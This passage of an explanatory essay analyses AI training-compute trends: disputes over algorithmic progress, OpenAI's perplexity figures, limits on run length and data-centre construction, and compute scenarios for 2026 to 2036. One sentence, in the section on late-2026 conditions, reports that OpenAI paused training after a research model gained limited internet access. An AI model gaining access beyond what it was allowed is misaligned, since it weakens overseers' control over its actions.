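Later work questions whether algorithmic progress can be separated from growth in compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes draws on a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues to dispute Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. He argues that much of that gain came from just two changes, both of which save more compute in larger models: the switch to the transformer, and DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data.

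Byrnes gives a hypothetical example. Suppose the transformer was *N* times as efficient as its predecessor in 2018 and, because models had become much larger, 10*N* times as efficient in 2025. This would count as a tenfold algorithmic gain over seven years under Epoch AI's method, or about 40% a year, even if nobody had changed the algorithm since 2018. Anyone training a large model would still benefit from the saving, but it would come from the increase in model size.

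Apart from those two changes, Byrnes credits improvements to the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. This is also Cotra's figure. Her estimate was therefore much too low for the total gain in efficiency, but perhaps about right for the part that doesn't depend on larger models.

Better data also accounts for some of what people call algorithmic progress. Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. He suggests how the roughly 600-fold saving might break down:

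6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

These factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. But GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational material, so a large contribution from data is plausible.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress may also count the same gain twice. Byrnes imagines a company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it adds chips, and whose engineers then bring it back to 60%. If the company calls this recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at full value, it overstates its progress. Byrnes suspects such double counting partly explains why Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year.

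Forecasts usually multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency, as if one could continue without the other. If many algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, a slowdown in compute would reduce both. Shulman similarly noted in 2023 that more compute also lets researchers run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If physical compute grows 3.6× a year and the algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale are only 1.3×, effective compute would grow 4.7× a year instead of 10.7×.

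### Whether enough growth remains

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasting at Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, accept that compute matters but doubt that enough growth remains. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu said that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet. He credited this growth with one major new capability for every three orders of magnitude: game playing, then language, then perhaps abstract reasoning and coding. He thought compute might grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable part of the world economy.

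At that rate, the remaining growth would bring only one more major capability. Besiroglu thought AI might still lack several, such as staying coherent over long projects and acting independently. Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this about five years earlier.

Aschenbrenner also expects the growth to run out, but concludes that AGI will most likely come first. The two sides disagree about how far away the threshold is, and growth rates can't settle that. In the worked example, three or four more orders of magnitude of physical compute, plus any algorithmic gains made in the meantime, would cover 3.5 to 7 of the 20 orders of magnitude. That gives a chance of 18% to 35%, below Shulman's 50% but well above the 7.5% of a slow decade.

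Besiroglu's count of capabilities is the weaker part of the argument. It relies on three or four examples, and someone else could divide the same history differently. Patel objected that some major advances had needed very little compute. He estimated that turning a language model into a chatbot took about 1% more compute, as did teaching it to reason. Besiroglu replied that these steps look easy only because years of larger models, better data and faster hardware came first. He said that building a reasoning model would have seemed impossible in 2015.

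Since then, AI has improved quickly at long tasks. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, models were progressing from tasks that take people hours towards those that take a day. This is faster progress on one of Besiroglu's missing capabilities than his count implied, though it doesn't establish that models can do every remote job.

Erdil also questions which trend to extrapolate. He argues that no existing measure tracks progress towards full automation. AI had automated so little of the economy by 2025 that extrapolating from that share would put full automation centuries away. He doesn't believe that forecast either, but it shows how much a forecast depends on which quantity the forecaster extrapolates.

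### Whether compute is the right measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's method altogether. He didn't think the computation an engineered system would need could be estimated from the computation in a brain or in the whole of evolution. He also expected new kinds of AI that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent, just as an airplane couldn't be built at any price in 1900 but could be in 1920. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

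Alexander replies that no such break had occurred by 2026. He thinks the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 changed the pace, but too little to count as a new paradigm. The oddest anchors also did little to distort Cotra's forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain learning tasks that last hours or days, would barely have changed the forecast.

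This is a better defense of the forecast than of the biological anchors, because if removing most of the biology barely changes the result, the detailed biological estimates contributed little. Yudkowsky was also right that the 2050s were too late, although existing methods improved faster than expected and did not need to be replaced. Even forecasters who accept his objection will find it hard to use, because they have no growth rate from which to estimate when an unknown breakthrough will arrive.

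The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, because compute that keeps growing eventually passes any threshold. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist overlooks the value of calculating when it will do so. But Nostalgebraist had also singled out the forecast of algorithmic progress as poorly supported, several years before it turned out to be the main error.

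### What OpenAI's perplexity figures show

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that help to test the link between compute and capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's models on its internal code after pre-training. Log-perplexity, the loss that scaling laws predict, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct token in a text. Lower values mean better predictions.

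| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |

Microsoft published its own figure in response, using OpenAI's test data, and placed its model roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

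The improvement was very uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2.

The flat years don't contradict the scaling laws, because OpenAI wasn't steadily increasing the training compute of its main models in that period. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

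The figures are stronger evidence against the idea that training compute alone predicts capability. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A forecaster who had watched only OpenAI's pre-training would have seen almost no progress during years when its models became far better at mathematics and programming. Part of the improvement came from using more compute when the model answers. According to Situational Awareness, about 16 times more compute during play could replace 10 times more in training in the board game Hex.

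The sharp improvement in 2026 is harder to interpret. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI automating the work. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute, or disclose the FLOP behind each model. If the power law found by Kaplan and colleagues applied here, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take roughly 40 times the effective compute. Growth of 10.7× a year would have multiplied effective compute by more than a thousand in three years. The comparison is crude, because the law was fitted to different text and ignores the unknown minimum below which no model's loss can fall. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that effective compute for pre-training grew as fast at OpenAI as the general trend suggests.

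The shape of the series may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, later models would look worse than they are, and correcting for it would remove some of the plateau. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that there may be a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test data were limited.

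Even an accurate loss forecast doesn't show which abilities will appear. OpenAI expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of pre-training advances as soon as 2027, like the one it recently produced in mathematics. Effective compute could then grow much faster than in any of these forecasts, without a matching increase in the size of training runs.

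## Whether the growth can continue

Training compute could plausibly keep growing about 3× a year until around 2030, somewhat slower than the recent 4× to 5×. After that, developers would have to spend a fast-rising share of world output to sustain that pace. Growth will then probably fall towards the rate at which computing gets cheaper, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

### The limit on run length

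Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth after 2018, and run length is the factor closest to its limit. If it grows 1.4× a year, it would reach a full year in 2028 or 2029. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculates that the largest runs could last 16 months in 2030.

A run that long would probably waste compute. Developers largely commit to their algorithms and hardware when a run starts. Starting later gets them better ones, but leaves less time before a given release date. Suppose better algorithms and chips multiply the value of a month's training by *g* each year. A run of *L* years that ends on a fixed date then has an effective compute proportional to *L* × *g*^(−*L*), which is highest when

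*L* = 1 ÷ ln *g*.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and computing per dollar improves 1.35× a year. Multiplying these gives a *g* of about 4.05, which makes the best length for a training run 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier language models will reach this limit around May 2027, though it could be as late as September 2029.

The limit depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If only 1.3× a year of that progress is independent of scale, as Steven Byrnes argues, the same formula gives 21 months. But competition probably sets a tighter limit than the formula. In a 2025 podcast with Sevilla, a colleague at Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman thought three to six months was reasonable, because much of the work of turning a model into a product can't start until pre-training ends.

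Edelman expected training compute to grow 2.5× to 3× a year if training runs stopped getting longer. This is consistent with Epoch AI's preferred rate for frontier models since 2018, which is 4.2× a year, or 3.0× after dividing by the 1.4× growth from longer runs. The same calculation reduces the faster rate for language models from 5× to 3.6×.

Developers could make up the difference for a while by giving the final run more of their chips. Edelman's example was Grok 3, which xAI trained on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that developers could also shift compute to the final run from other R&D. But a developer can use up this slack only once. To grow 5× a year on hardware that grows 3×, it must raise the final run's share of its chips by two-thirds every year, so doubling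 the share would sustain that growth for about 16 months.

### How fast companies can build

Once runs stop getting longer, growth depends on bigger clusters. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, which counts from the first visible land clearing to when the site's total power passes one gigawatt. The dates are approximate because satellite images and permits appear at irregular intervals.

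Quartz (2026) reported that five sites were due to reach a gigawatt in 2026. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment could draw 1,037 megawatts at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, 946 at Colossus 2, and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Cooling and other overheads add roughly a fifth to these figures, which puts the first two sites above a gigawatt and Abilene just below.

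The record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity was doubling faster, every seven months.

Known plans suggest slower growth in power. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would mean power doubling about every 16 months from New Carlisle's current size. Companies may still announce bigger sites, but at typical building speeds, any site due to open in mid-2028 should already be under construction.

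Bigger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI estimates how the lead time depends on the size of the investment:

| Investment in compute | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
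| $300 billion | building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors don't know what returns to expect, so they prefer to expand in steps and see what each one returns before funding the next. Longer lead times lengthen these steps and slow growth. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's compute, worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2× a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if that rate continued. Accounting for longer lead times moved the date to about 2035.

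Epoch AI itself says the effect could be half as large, and companies can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Spending hasn't slowed yet either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives current rates of 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic, both above the 2.2× in the forecast.

### Four constraints on a run in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, given four constraints. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of growth at 4× a year would bring that to about the same figure.

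| Constraint | Expected supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

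**Power.** The study started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts including cooling. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts.

It expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, of which one company could use about 8 for a single training run. That total now looks too low. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* expects US AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. A later forecast by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, reported by Modern Power Systems, puts US capacity above 50 gigawatts by 2030.

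The study assumed that chip output would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. At those rates, the computing capacity sold would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year, and it has actually grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total supply would have to be about 100 million H100-equivalents for that run to be possible. At the current growth rate, the world's stock will pass that level in 2027.

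The study also correctly identified chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the two bottlenecks. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that these, rather than the processors themselves, had limited the supply of AI chips in 2025.

**Data.** The study's assumptions about data are now the most outdated. It assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 800 trillion tokens. The indexed web has roughly 500 trillion, and Epoch AI thought images and video could roughly double that. But many leading models now use a mixture-of-experts design and train best on far more text. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) suggests 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one in 32 of its weights at a time. At that ratio, the same run would need about 2,800 trillion tokens.

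Nesov cites an experiment in which training on the same dataset for up to five passes worked nearly as well as using new text, and further passes still helped somewhat up to about fifteen. Developers can also generate data with existing models, which Epoch AI thought might double the compute needed. A data shortage is therefore more likely to make large runs less useful than to prevent them, and developers could put the compute into reinforcement learning instead.

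Latency could limit the size of training runs, because batches run one after another and bigger models take longer to process each one. Distance between data centres adds to the delay. In Epoch AI's example, data centres on an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop need 110 milliseconds to synchronise. That still allows about 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so latency shouldn't matter much before 2030.

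The 2030 estimate has held up well overall. Training compute would have to grow 3.0× a year to get from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, which is about the growth rate that remains once training runs stop getting longer. Sevilla and Edelman guessed 10²⁹ FLOP, which would require growth of 2.6× a year.

### The leading supercomputer of 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reaches a similar scale by extrapolating hardware trends. By June 2030, the leading system would have two million chips. Its hardware would cost $200 billion, and the facility housing it another $90 billion. It would draw 9 gigawatts and have a peak speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months.

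Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of the world's output that year, so obtaining that many looks achievable. Supplying the power is harder, because no known industrial site draws several gigawatts, and 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors.

Construction has kept up with this projection so far. The first one-gigawatt system was projected for June 2027, and New Carlisle passed that size by November 2026. The plans for Fairwater match the two gigawatts projected for mid-2028. The projection then requires a fourfold increase in two years, and none of the largest plans known to Epoch AI yet includes a site of that size.

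Developers may never need 9 gigawatts of power at a single site. Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that faster connections between sites would cost little compared with the chips. Splitting a training run across sites avoids the limits of a local grid, but it doesn't reduce what the developer spends on chips.

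### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov argues that money will run short first. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had a peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He expected the full Abilene site to reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2026, roughly 160 times as much. That is growth of 3.55× a year. Cheaper computing accounts for only about 1.4× a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

| Year | Cost of a leading training system |
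|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov considers the 2028 figure "borderline plausible" and the 2030 figure implausible unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only 1.4× a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful from 2022 to 2028, but at the slower pace another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

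Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 by looking at the industry's total spending. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI chips, growth of 4× a year would require the whole industry to grow that fast. With computing per dollar improving 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow 2.7× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of current world output.

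The slowdown could be gradual. If the total capacity of the stock of chips is growing 2.6× a year and spending on chips stops growing, the capacity sold each year would still grow 1.49× annually because chips keep improving. The stock's capacity would then grow about 1.9× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third.

Nesov's long-run rate may also be too low. One reader replied that chip production could keep growing 1.3× a year and chip performance 1.2×, for combined growth of 1.56× a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Chip makers' profit margins may shrink too when demand stops rising so fast. Nesov answers that this could cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which would save less than three years.

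Rising revenue is the strongest reason to think companies can keep paying for larger systems. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 would cost about $28 billion a year if a company used it for five years. That looks affordable, since OpenAI already expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A $770 billion system used for the same five years would cost about $154 billion a year. OpenAI's plan to spend $856 billion from 2026 to 2030 averages $171 billion a year, which would pay for one such system and leave very little for serving users.

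That puts the slowdown closer to 2030 than to 2028. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* similarly forecasts fairly fast growth until 2029–2031, when AI companies would each be spending about $100 billion a year on compute.

### Conditions in late 2026

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might deviate from its trend. Signs of each appeared in 2026.

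The largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course for $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It has been growing about 70% a year. Computing per dollar has been improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, so the computing this spending can buy has been growing about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), the same as the recent growth in the capacity sold. Any slowdown in this spending would therefore soon slow growth in the supply of chips.

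These companies have paid for most of the expansion out of their profits, but Epoch AI projected in June that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders. In August, Epoch AI still thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, based on a case study of Anthropic. But in November, AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about financing, returns and a political slowdown in construction, according to Reuters in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

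Grid connections are slow even for well-funded companies. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that connecting a new US power plant to the grid took about five years and that transmission lines took about ten years to complete. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency still named grid delays as a limit on data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

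Local opposition has grown too. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The measures were in only ten states, so developers can still build elsewhere, but finding another site takes time. If a developer plans to triple its compute each year, a one-year delay leaves it with a third of what it had planned for that date.

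Laboratories have also slowed down by choice, though only briefly. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. If compute grows 5× a year, an 11-day pause lowers compute on any later date by about 5%. A pause would have to last months to show up in the long-run trend.

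### The decade from 2026 to 2036

The scenarios below start in late 2026 with a largest training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is between Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and the unofficial estimate for Mythos 5.

- In the fast case, compute grows 4× a year until 2030 and 2.5× after that. This requires AI to speed up economic growth enough to pay for it.
- In the middle case, it grows 3× a year until 2030, when spending levels off, and then 1.56×.
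- In the slow case, it grows 2.5× a year until 2028 and then 1.4×.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Largest run in 2036 (FLOP) | 6 × 10³¹ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| Growth over the decade | 63,000× | 1,200× | 92× |
| Orders of magnitude | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Cost of the largest run in 2036 | about $800 billion | about $14 billion | about $1 billion |

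These cost estimates are rough. They are based on the assumptions that the 2026 run used 200,000 H100s for 72 days, that each chip cost $45,000 including its share of the data centre, and that the chips last five years. That comes to about $360 million before electricity. For later years, the amount of computing a dollar buys is assumed to grow 1.4× a year.

The middle case fits the evidence best. The fast case ends with a single training run that costs about as much as the largest cloud companies' combined capital spending in 2026. The slow case looks too low for the next two years, given the data centers already under construction. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, which is more than the slow case projects even for 2030.

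By the fitted rates, frontier training compute grew by 6.2 to 7.0 orders of magnitude from 2016 to 2026, more than it would grow over the next decade in any of these scenarios. The record for a single training run grew by 4.9 to 5.3 orders of magnitude, and the fast case would nearly match that. In the middle case, compute would grow by about half as many orders of magnitude as in the last decade. In the slow case, it would grow by only slightly more than the 1.7 orders of magnitude typical of a decade before 2010.
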